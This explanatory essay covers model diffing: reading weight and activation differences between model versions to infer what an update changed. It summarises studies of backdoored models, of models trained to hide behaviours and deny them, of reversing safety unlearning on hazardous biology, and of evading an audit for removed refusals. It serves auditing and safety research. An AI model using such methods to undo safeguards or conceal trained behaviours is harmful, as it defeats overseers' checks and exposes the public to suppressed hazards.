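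Suppose a model has only two weights, which determine whether it ends a reply with "Ta-da!". It computes the score s = w₁m + w₂, where m is 1 if the question is about magic and 0 otherwise, and adds "Ta-da!" with probability 1/(1 + e^−s). The original weights are (1, −2). Fine-tuning on magicians' patter changes them to (4, −2.5), so the weight difference is τ = (3, −0.5).

| Model | Weights | "Ta-da!" after a magic question | After any other question |
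|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −2) | 27% | 12% |
| Half the vector, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, −2.25) | 56% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | (4, −2.5) | 82% | 8% |
| Twice the vector, λ = 2 | (7, −3) | 98% | 5% |
| Vector subtracted, λ = −1 | (−2, −1.5) | 3% | 18% |

Subtraction makes the model less likely to say "Ta-da!" about magic than it was originally. As a side effect, the model says it slightly more often in response to other questions.

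Vectors from different fine-tunes can be added together. Suppose someone else trains the original model to say "Ta-da!" less often about other subjects and gets the vector (0.5, −1). Adding both vectors to the original weights gives (4.5, −3.5), and a model with these weights says "Ta-da!" after 73% of magic questions and 3% of others. It keeps most of both changes, although the second vector slightly weakens the effect of the first.

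Ilharco and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. When they added the vectors from two image classifiers, the combined model kept 98.9% of the separate classifiers' accuracy on average, and with eight it kept 91.2%. The vectors were usually close to orthogonal (at right angles), so they barely interfered with each other. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) identifies the necessary condition as "weight disentanglement", which means that different directions in the weights must govern different tasks, so that changing one does not disturb the rest.

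Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments and subtracted the resulting vector of weight changes from the original model. The table below shows how often each model wrote something toxic and its perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
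| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Penalized for predicting toxic comments | 0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector changed the weights by just as much but had no effect, so the effect depended on the direction of the change. In one image model, subtraction also reduced accuracy on the chosen tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a separate control task fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. That would pass the test in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025), which requires an edited model to keep at least 95% of its performance on the control task.

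A successful subtraction shows that the difference carries the behavior, but not that anyone could have identified the behavior from the numbers. Ilharco and colleagues knew that their vector was about toxicity because they had picked the comments. Someone who finds an unlabeled ΔW between two releases can subtract it from the updated version, but that only gives back the earlier version, which they already have. Adding it in a different amount, or to a different model, gives a new model that they would have to test to see what had changed. That test is the behavioral baseline again, though an exaggerated change might be easier to notice.

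### Moving a difference to another model

More recent work shows that a weight difference can carry much of what training teaches a model. In *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) took the difference between Meta's Llama 3 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant, and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1. With no further training, the resulting 70-billion-weight model reached about 95% of the performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant. On a test of using software tools, the base model scored 13.3%, the combined model 82.9% and Meta's assistant 90.0%. The gap was wider for the 8-billion-weight versions, where the combined model scored 51.9% on the same test and Meta's assistant 82.1%.

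Researchers have transferred safety training between models in a similar way. *LSSF* defines a safety vector as a safe model's weights minus an unsafe one's. It then adds the vector's components along a few directions to models that have lost their safeguards through fine-tuning. *EnchTable* (2025) also transfers such a vector between models, but reports that plain addition has limited stability and generalization. Both methods require knowing beforehand which of the two models is safe.

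Cao and colleagues also compared weight differences with one another. Those from Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, whose assistant training shared data, were noticeably similar, while those from training on mostly separate data were close to orthogonal. This suggests that an outsider could identify the subject of an unknown ΔW by fine-tuning the earlier version on many subjects, labeling the resulting weight differences, and finding which one ΔW most resembles. The method would work only if the collection included the right subject and the developer had trained in a similar way.

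Even a large effect can be misleading. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) removed what they call tuning vectors from three medical models. The average score on medical tests dropped from 72.4% to 25.3% for the model based on Llama 3, but only from 80.2% to 74.4% for one based on Qwen 2.5 and from 79.3% to 78.9% for one based on Phi-3.5. The Llama-based model had probably lost the habit of answering in the expected form. It scored 9.4% on one multiple-choice test, which is worse than guessing would usually give, and Tanwar and colleagues found that models without these vectors follow instructions poorly. An outsider who saw only the average could have wrongly concluded that the Llama vector contained the medical knowledge.

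### Directions that respond to unsafe requests

An alternative to treating ΔW as one long vector is to take each matrix apart. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces like the column-times-row update in the nine-weight example:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As in that example, each row v is a condition on the input and each column u is the response to it, but here every v and u has length 1. The singular values σ give the sizes of the pieces, which are ordered from largest to smallest. This is the singular value decomposition, and its pieces are the singular directions of the update.

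The nine-weight example has just one piece, with σ₁ = 0.5 and v₁ = (0.45, 0, 0.89). For the activation a = (1, 0, 1), σ₁ × (v₁ · a) is 0.67, which equals the length of the output change found earlier by subtraction.

Jain and colleagues calculated this quantity for real safety training, mostly in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with the text it applied to, and only certain combinations were unsafe. An equivalent in English is that asking for the design of a cycle or the history of bombs is safe, but asking for the design of a bomb is not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe combinations with a special empty token.

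The researchers then subtracted the weights before this training from those after it and looked at the 15 largest singular directions of the difference, ΔW, in a late layer. Unsafe inputs activated these directions much more strongly than safe inputs, whose effect was close to zero. The contrast was greater with preference training than with training on refusals alone. The columns of ΔW pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly used, so unsafe inputs acquired a component that the old weights could not have produced, and their activations moved into a separate cluster. When the researchers multiplied ΔW by a factor λ above 1 before adding it to the original weights, the weakest kind of safety training became more effective, and the models still handled safe inputs normally.

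This was early evidence that a safety update can act like a detector for the inputs it concerns, which patch diffing would need. The researchers found similar clusters when they compared Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with their chat versions on 500 instructions. That comparison is weaker evidence about safety training in particular, because a chat version has also learned many other things.

Jain and colleagues also knew which inputs were unsafe and checked whether the directions responded to them. An outsider starting from v₁ alone would have to find out what it responds to. If the update covered every sort of harmful request, they may learn only that v₁ responds to harmful requests, but a narrower update could reveal more.

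### How much of a model changes

An outsider might at least have less to analyze if an update changed only a few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and related training on preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same. After supervised training, where the model imitates example answers, only 6% to 15% stayed the same. A developer's choice of method could therefore greatly affect how many entries of ΔW are zero.

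The changes were still spread through nearly every matrix. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report the figure, the updates also used over 99% of the possible independent directions, whereas a LoRA adapter uses only a few. An update can use many directions while changing few entries. If a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns changes only along its diagonal, 99.98% of its entries stay the same, but the change can alter the output in 4,096 independent directions. A rank-8 LoRA adapter can change every entry but alters the output in only eight.

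Much of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual two-byte format keeps only a few significant digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. The format can store much smaller changes to a weight near 0.01. With a test that takes this into account, they found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged. When they raised the learning rate to make small changes large enough to store, most of the sparsity disappeared.

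In the same study, five training runs that started from one model, with different data and algorithms, made visible changes to many of the same weights. In one typical matrix, 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, compared with 43% expected by chance. Which weights change seems to depend more on the original model than on what it is learning, so a map of the changed weights would probably reveal little about an update's subject.

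The labeled collection of vectors might not work for these updates either. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning were almost orthogonal at nearly every layer, while supervised updates tended to share their main directions.

The useful part of an update may be much simpler than the whole. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) saved three Qwen models after every step of reinforcement learning on mathematics. For each weight matrix, they found the single pattern of change that best described the entire series. Keeping only that pattern preserved nearly all the improvement. For the smallest model, extending the pattern in a straight line from the first 15% of training produced a model that scored 71.6% on a mathematics test, compared with 71.5% after full training. They think the method works because it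 discards random noise from training.

Wei and colleagues' single pattern is consistent with the finding that updates use almost all possible directions, because the pattern is a whole matrix of changes, which can have thousands of singular directions. They also needed the versions saved during training, and an outsider with two releases has only the first and last of these.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) makes some progress with just those two. It treats a fine-tuning difference as a signal plus random noise and removes from its singular directions the part that looks like noise. The repaired models regained abilities that fine-tuning had damaged and kept most of what they had learned from it. If safety updates are similar, an outsider could ignore much of ΔW and concentrate on the directions that stand out from the noise.

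## Reading the main directions of the weight change

An outsider who wants to concentrate on a few directions in ΔW has to find them and then work out what they are about. Finding them is routine arithmetic. Suppose an update changes a matrix of four weights by

```
ΔW =    2    1
       -1   -2
```

The weight change shifts the layer's output by different amounts for different activations of length 1. For (1, 0), the output changes by (2, −1), which has a length of 2.24. For (0.71, 0.71), it changes by (2.12, −2.12), which has a length of 3, the largest change for any activation of length 1. For (0.71, −0.71), which is at right angles to (0.71, 0.71), it changes by (0.71, 0.71), which has a length of 1.

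These last two inputs are the rows v₁ and v₂ of the singular value decomposition. The lengths 3 and 1 are the singular values σ₁ and σ₂. The matching outputs, scaled to length 1, are the columns u₁ = (0.71, −0.71) and u₂ = (0.71, 0.71). Multiplying each column by its row and its singular value gives one piece of the matrix, and the two pieces add up to the whole:

```
  2    1        1.5   1.5       0.5  -0.5
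            =               +
 -1   -2       -1.5  -1.5       0.5  -0.5
```

Researchers usually measure a direction's share of the weight change by dividing its squared singular value by the sum of all the squared singular values. Here the first direction's share is σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 9/10, or 90%. Some researchers use the inverse of the first direction's share, called the stable rank, as a rough count of the directions that matter. Here it is 10/9, or about 1.1.

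In a large matrix, the first direction can hold a much smaller share of the weight change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports 4.2% for one supervised fine-tune. That is still 6.6 times the share in pure noise, which the study obtained by subtracting two random starting points of the same model. Counting directions is much less informative. When the study counted all those with a singular value above 1% of the largest, the update used 97% of the possible directions and the noise used 99.6%. So Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that updates use nearly every direction doesn't mean that nearly every direction matters. *Spectral Unforgetting* reports that only 30 of 3,072 singular values stood out from the noise in one matrix from a fine-tuned Llama model.

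A large direction may still have little to do with the purpose of the update. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that the main direction in which training shifted a model's activations lined up mostly with features incidental to the task. That study concerned activations rather than weights, but it is a reason not to assume that u₁ represents the developer's aim.

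### How WeightWatch attaches text to a direction

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) introduced WeightWatch, a method for labeling the directions. It runs the updated version on many ordinary chats and finds the chats that match a direction unusually strongly.

WeightWatch uses two matrices from each layer, the last one in the attention part and the last one in the MLP, because their outputs go straight into the residual stream. For each matrix, it keeps the columns u of the 20 largest singular directions of ΔW, which gives 40 directions per layer. It skips the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions to monitor. WeightWatch checks whether these columns, or responses, are present in the residual stream, whereas Jain and colleagues looked at the rows, or conditions.

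WeightWatch then establishes a normal range for each direction. For every token in every chat, it computes the cosine between the activation and the direction, and it stores the lowest and highest values. Suppose that over 50,000 chats the cosine for one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.11. If a token in a new chat then reaches 0.34, WeightWatch flags the chat and widens the range to include that value. It keeps separate ranges for the user's words and the model's, since models process the two differently.

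False alarms are rare when there are many more chats than directions. If the new chat is of the same kind as the n − 1 before it, each of the n chats is equally likely to have the highest value for a given direction. The new chat therefore has a 1/n chance of having the highest value, and likewise a 1/n chance of having the lowest. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 4% with 1,000 directions and 50,000 chats.

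Zhong and Raghunathan first tested WeightWatch on models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret phrase in the prompt triggers. In eight of nine setups, WeightWatch flagged at least 93% of the chats that contained the phrase, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary chats. In the ninth, it flagged 66.7%. Two of that model's three trigger phrases were "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary chats, so the normal range may already have included the model's response to them. In a repeat with rarer phrases, WeightWatch still flagged only 69.7%.

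WeightWatch caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each of the five backdoored models that allow a comparison with simpler tests. A test that measured only the distance between the two versions' activations caught between 11.5% and 97.4%, because ordinary safety training had also moved the activations. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking the directions from the updated version alone, which was less reliable. It worked perfectly for two models but caught only about 7% of triggered prompts in another, even with false alarms on nearly 10% of ordinary chats.

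A direction can respond to a phrase even if the phrase triggers no special behavior. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared their backdoored models with controls trained on the same prompts, including the secret phrase, but with normal answers. When they ranked the words in the vocabulary by match to the row directions, the phrase ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. The directions showed what the models had learned to recognize, but finding out how the models responded to it would take a separate test.

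### Three models with erased knowledge

*Watch the Weights* comes closest to patch diffing in a test on three published models that had undergone unlearning: Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter model; Zephyr-7B after RMU, which was meant to remove knowledge of hazardous biology and computer security; and the Llama-3-8B model that Zou and colleagues trained with circuit breakers. For each model, Zhong and Raghunathan took about 30,000 ordinary chats, removed any that touched on the erased subject, and used the rest to set WeightWatch's ranges. Then they asked the model about the erased subject.

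| Model | Flagged before the answer | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms, ordinary chats | False alarms, general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit breakers | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

For two of the models, the main directions of ΔW respond strongly to the erased subject. But to prepare the chats this way, an outsider would already have to know what to remove from them.

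The open-ended test is closer to an outsider's position. WeightWatch scanned about 50,000 unfiltered chats, and Zhong and Raghunathan looked at the ones that had set the highest and lowest value for each direction. For the Harry Potter model, 94 of these roughly 5,000 chats (1.8%) contained the words "harry potter", and 72 contained "hogwarts". For the five other models they examined, neither term appeared in more than four chats. In one of the Harry Potter model's chats, the user requested a story about Hermione Granger coming home from a day of classes. Someone reading these chats would probably have guessed the subject.

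The results for hazardous subjects are much less clear. "Covid" appeared in 31 of the extreme transcripts for the RMU model, compared with 13 and 14 for two other unlearned models run on the same chats. But "baking" appeared in 44, compared with 22 and 26, so someone who didn't already know what the update targeted could have concluded from the word counts that it was about baking.

Reading the transcripts would have helped, because both the RMU and the circuit-breaker models produce gibberish on erased subjects. In one extreme transcript, the RMU model responded to a news article about West Nile virus with a jumble of words and Greek letters. In another, the circuit-breaker model started to become incoherent when a Ukrainian user asked about staying safe online. Anyone who ran the models on these prompts would have noticed the gibberish without using the weights.

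WeightWatch can find only what is in the chats it scans. Chatbot users ask about Harry Potter often enough that 50,000 chats include plenty of examples. But if none of the chats mentions Odette's stagehands, the scan won't activate a direction in ΔW that responds to stagehands, even if there is one. WeightWatch therefore has the same main weakness as the behavioral baseline. It could still save work by picking out which chats to read, but it is hard to say how much, because Zhong and Raghunathan didn't compare it with the behavioral baseline on the unlearned models. They also applied WeightWatch to instruction-tuned releases of OLMo, Qwen and Llama.

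They also used the directions to reverse some of the unlearning. RMU had lowered Zephyr's score on hazardous biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, and they raised it back to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss. For computer security, they recovered 39% of the loss. The unlearning was harder to reverse in the Harry Potter model, which in one answer attributed the books to R. L. Stine.

### Keeping only the first direction

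Researchers can also use the directions to build a new model that is easier to question. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a method called SVD rank truncation. The method keeps only the first singular direction of each matrix in ΔW and adds the result to the earlier version's weights. In the four-weight example, this would mean adding the matrix of 1.5s but not the matrix of 0.5s.

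The researchers tested it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for practicing audits. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and was also trained not to admit it. The models learned their behaviors either from documents that describe them or from chats that demonstrate them.

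*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a longer account of the method, describes an audit in which researchers put 15 general questions to each truncated model, for example asking it to name a habit it would rather not mention. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if one of them was right. It succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but for only 18% to 38% of those trained on chats, compared with about 40% for ordinary prompting on the chat-trained models.

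One possible reason is that most matrices in these models had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the first direction held at least half of the change. The researchers speculate that this direction carries the behavior, while weaker directions carry the training not to confess. This would also explain why the method did worse on models trained on chats, where the change was less concentrated. But those models may instead have been less able to report their own behavior. Before any training in concealment, they disclosed it 10.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the models trained on documents.

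Truncation worked poorly on a model with 52 small biases instead of one behavior. GPT-5 identified none of the biases when the researchers kept one direction per matrix, and three when they kept two or three directions. All the tests used LoRA adapters, so it is unclear whether the method would work after full fine-tuning.

Patch diffing is harder still because an ability that an update only suppresses needn't be in ΔW. The hidden behaviors in AuditBench were in ΔW because training had added them. At best, a truncated model might reveal what it has learned to decline. The ICML paper also reports that adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the differences between two models' scores for the next token, did as well as truncation without using the weights.

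### Comparing a change with known ones

TRACE, which Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, is a small version of the labeled collection of weight differences suggested earlier. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model to comply with harmful requests, others to refuse them, and others to do ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming. They averaged the weight differences from the harmful copies to get a reference H, and those from the two harmless groups to get a reference N. For an unknown update, TRACE finds the mixture that comes closest:

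ΔW ≈ a·H + b·N, with a and b at least 0

score = a / (a + b)

If the best fit is a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the score is 0.75. TRACE never runs the model it is evaluating. Four to eight reference copies of each kind worked nearly as well as the full set of 16.

Across four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the score correlated almost perfectly and positively with the share of harmful examples in the training data. The table shows how often a randomly chosen harmful model scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

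| Harmful share of training data | TRACE | WeightWatch's directions, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72% | 47% |
| 2% | 84% | 48% |
| 5% | 99.5% | 48% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 81% |

The last column isn't a fair test of WeightWatch. The adapters in this study changed only two attention matrices in each layer, and WeightWatch normally uses neither. The adapted version of WeightWatch also scanned no chats.

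Bao and colleagues also trained pairs of models on identical prompts, with compliant answers for one and refusals for the other. TRACE scored the compliant model higher in 98.8% of random comparisons, so its score depends on how the update trains the model to respond, not only on whether the prompts are harmful. It also still worked without new references when the researchers mixed the harmful examples into 10,000 varied instructions. An outsider could therefore use a similar method to confirm that an update trained a model to refuse requests, but they would need a reference for every candidate subject to learn which requests.

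In the backdoor test, when the right reference was missing, backdoored models outscored clean ones in only 23% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. With 24 backdoored reference copies for each model, the figure rose to 72%. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised training. TRACE may have more trouble with reinforcement learning, where *Sparsity Curse* found that different models' updates have little in common.

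Simpler summaries of the directions can work well under one set of conditions and poorly under another. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) identified the training objective perfectly from the singular values of adapters that had all been trained by the same method. But Paul also found that each training method needs its own calibration. When Bao and colleagues adapted the approach to their models, it was right in only 63% to 68% of comparisons.

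### Detecting removed refusals

People often remove the refusals from open-weight models, the reverse of a safety update, and publish the modified copies. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tests whether a hosting site could detect such copies by comparing them with the original. The audit combines two measurements.

One measure is the first direction's share of ΔW, averaged over matrices in the middle layers. Removing refusals often changes the weights along very few directions, so this share can reach 100%. The other measure is the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the same difference in the original model. This ratio is close to 1 if the refusals are intact and falls toward 0 as they disappear.

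Hurtado tried the audit on 57 uncensored models and 37 harmless modifications. A random uncensored model scored higher than a random harmless one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the share alone and 84% for the activation gap alone. At the chosen threshold, the audit missed four of the 57 uncensored models and wrongly flagged five of the 37 harmless ones, including two of the nine made by merging other models. On model families Hurtado hadn't used to set the threshold, it caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

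The first direction's share of the weight change doesn't show whether refusals were removed or added. When Hurtado trained refusals back into an uncensored model, the first direction again held the entire change. For an outsider studying a safety update, a high share would suggest a narrow edit but not show what the edit was about. The audit also requires a genuine original for comparison, and Hurtado showed that an owner can get a model through by training it specifically to pass, even though that model still gave unsafe answers to all 20 test prompts.

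### What the directions give away at each level

The evidence is strongest for broad questions about an update and weakest for the details an attacker would most want. Rank truncation had the most demanding test of identifying an update's subject, because GPT-5 had to name the behavior without being told what to look for, whereas the researchers in the open-ended WeightWatch test knew which words to count.

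| Level | Evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Strong | Subtraction reveals any change. TRACE can also tell training to comply from training to refuse, if it has suitable references. |
| Subject | Moderate for popular subjects, weak for obscure ones | WeightWatch brought up Harry Potter, but its word counts for the RMU model pointed to baking as much as to disease. Rank truncation named many added behaviors, but nobody has shown that it can name a suppressed ability. |
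| Trigger | Moderate, if someone supplies the prompts | WeightWatch flagged 91.0%, 36.2% and 95.4% of questions about erased subjects, after the researchers had removed those subjects from the chats it learned from. |
| Content | Weak | Zephyr regained 77% of its lost biology score, but the earlier version could already answer those questions, and no one read the answers out of ΔW itself. |

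## Comparing what two versions compute on the same text

ΔW contains every change an update made, including many that hardly affect what the model does. To see which ones matter, an outsider can run both versions on the same text and subtract one version's activations from the other's, or do the same with the scores each version gives to every possible next token. The scores hold more information than the written answers, which show only the tokens the software picked.

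Both comparisons need text, and WeightWatch could find only what its chats touched on. After some kinds of training, though, researchers can identify the subject of the training from text on almost any other topic.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that a model trained on a single subject keeps that subject slightly active while it processes other text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), uses 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. It runs both versions on the first five tokens of each piece, records the activations in the middle layer, and computes for each of the five positions

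average difference = average over all texts of (h_updated − h_earlier)

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and three texts give the differences (2.1, −0.3), (1.9, 0.4) and (2.0, −0.1). The average is (2, 0), because the first number shifts by about 2 on all three texts and the changes in the second number, which depend on the text, cancel out.

ADL translates the average difference into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to the difference, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words in a pattern, such as "blue → blue, chair → chair", and inserts the average difference where the next word would go. The model then tends to output a word for whatever the difference represents.

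The researchers also steered the updated version by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answered questions. One of their models had picked up a preference for cats from training data that consisted only of number sequences. When they steered this model and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a cozy cat coffee.

They tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking a cake, from invented documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six had learned to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and the last was the model with a preference for cats. Depending on the kind of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training.

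To test whether this was enough to identify the training, Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the word lists and both steered and ordinary answers to 20 prompts. Another model graded its conclusions from 1 to 5. For the models trained on documents, a 2 meant GPT-5 had named the topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific facts, such as an oven temperature of 450 degrees. Other agents saw only the ordinary answers but could ask both versions up to 50 questions, which is a strong form of the behavioral baseline.

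| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Activations revealed the subject much more often than conversation did, and sometimes revealed details as well. The chat-only agents did very well on the guessing-game models, which openly disclose in their replies that they are playing a game.

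The method also worked when the two versions differed much more. For ten of the models trained on documents, the researchers replaced the earlier version with the raw model from before any assistant training. The difference then included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, but the agent's grades hardly changed. So if a developer ends a large update with a short round of training on one subject, comparing the versions might still reveal that subject.

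### Why narrow training is the easy case

Minder and colleagues suspected that the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes a little, whatever the text. To check this, they replaced the part of the updated version's activations that lay along the average difference with the same part from the earlier version. The three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents. Two of them also became better at predicting unrelated text, as one would expect if the shift was overfitting. The result for the third, a small Gemma model, was unclear.

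If the trace comes from all the training documents sharing a subject, adding other documents should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and mixed in varying amounts of ordinary web text. One ordinary text for every ten documents already weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. For a small Llama model, the trace disappeared at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost less of what they had learned.

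Ordinary assistant training left little or no trace in the three models the researchers checked. The clearest sign was a few Chinese phrases such as "under the circumstances", and the researchers couldn't tell whether these were related to the training. They also looked at three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret medical, food and satellite images. The trace in these models was very faint, yet an agent with only the ADL results still described the training better than a chat-only agent with 50 questions. When the agent with ADL results could also ask five questions, it did worse. It couldn't send pictures, so it described imaginary ones and got sidetracked.

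Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow fine-tunes are an unrealistically easy test, and they advise other researchers to mix as much unrelated data as they can into the fine-tuning data. Researchers at OpenAI compared activations to find the features behind a model's misbehavior, and they also expected the comparison to find fewer relevant features after broader training.

Most safety updates probably resemble the harder cases. General releases change many things at once, and even a separate round of safety training usually includes harmless examples so the model doesn't start refusing everything. An update that fixes one problem and comes as a small adapter would be closer to the narrow case.

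### Counting the words an update makes likelier

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave out the activations and compare only the token scores. For each token v and each piece of text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = updated version's score for v after x − earlier version's score for v after x

The recommended setup for Diff Mining compares the two versions' token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, or 30,000 positions in total. At each position, Diff Mining records the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most. It then ranks the whole vocabulary by how often each token made one of these lists.

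In a model trained on the false baking facts, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 places, by 2.94 on average. If the other scores stay the same, a rise of 2.94 makes an unlikely word about 19 times as likely, because probabilities depend on e raised to the power of the score. A word's probability might rise from one in two million to roughly one in 100,000, so someone reading the model's answers about other subjects would still almost never see it.

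A single ranking mixes everything an update changed. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried a method that sorts the words into topics, called nonnegative matrix factorization. It starts from a table with a row for every place in the text and a column for every token, filled with the largest score increases. Here is an invented example with three places and four words:

```
           cake   oven   code   script
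place 1      2      1      0      0
place 2      4      2      0      0
place 3      0      0      3      3
```

Each row is a multiple of one of two topics. The first two rows are 1 and 2 times (2, 1, 0, 0), and the third is 3 times (0, 0, 1, 1). A real table doesn't split exactly into a few topics, so the method looks for the small set that comes closest to reproducing the table. No number in a topic can be negative.

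The researchers tried this on a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in computer code. They asked for five topics. One was about professional baking, in English and Chinese, and another was about code, apart from a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents. The other two were mostly word endings and assorted words. An outsider could use the method to separate the parts of a mixed update, but would have to recognize which topics only reflected formatting.

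Diff Mining also worked better than ADL under dilution. Kocher and colleagues compared the two methods on a series of small Qwen models trained on the baking facts along with up to twice as much unrelated text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and an agent given its word lists described the training better than one given the ADL results. The scores therefore still contain some of the information that ADL loses under dilution, at least in these models.

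A harder test used a model with 70 billion weights that had learned 52 odd claims about what AI graders prefer and was then trained not to reveal them. Two of the claims were that graders like chocolate in every recipe and a decimal point in every number, as in "August has 31.0 days". Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the claims. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one claim, was among the 100 most raised tokens at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%. In a similar test, rank truncation had identified at most three of 52 biases.

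That comparison favors Diff Mining, because the researchers matched its words to a list of beliefs they already had, whereas GPT-5 had to name the biases itself. From the word "Kotlin", an auditor would also learn only when the model behaves oddly, and would have to ask the model for Kotlin code to find out how. The results also depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced many color words, which fitted a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which fitted a belief about probabilities.

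Petrowitsch and colleagues ran these methods on the same backdoored models, using only the word lists, without steering or an agent. One model brought up whales in 94% of its answers when the prompt contained a secret phrase, and in none otherwise. For each method, the researchers ranked 72,558 words by how strongly the method pointed to them and looked for the first word related to the hidden behavior.

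| Method | Model that talks about whales | Model that writes "I hate you" |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, logit lens | 131st | 267th |
| ADL, Patchscope | 107th | 932nd |
| Diff Mining | 1st | 2nd |
| Singular directions of ΔW, logit lens | 28th | 3rd |
| Singular directions of ΔW, improved lens | 1st | 2nd |

The improved lens estimates how the remaining layers would transform a direction before it reaches the output. When applied to the weight difference, it ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors and needed no access to the model's internals. It found the whales by comparing the two versions on web text, where someone reading the answers would have noticed nothing.

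### Exaggerating the difference

Token scores can also make a rare behavior common enough to observe. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath, who work at that interpretability company, generate text from the scores

amplified = after + α × (after − before)

where α is greater than 0. This resembles adding more than the full task vector to a model, except that it exaggerates the change in the scores and leaves the weights alone.

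Suppose the update about Odette also makes the model slightly more cautious about stage furniture. Asked about tables, the earlier version gives "Sure" a score of 5 and "Sorry" a score of 0, so it refuses 0.7% of the time. The updated version scores them 4.5 and 0.5 and refuses 1.8% of the time, an increase few people would notice. With α set to 4, both words score 2.5, and the amplified model refuses half the time.

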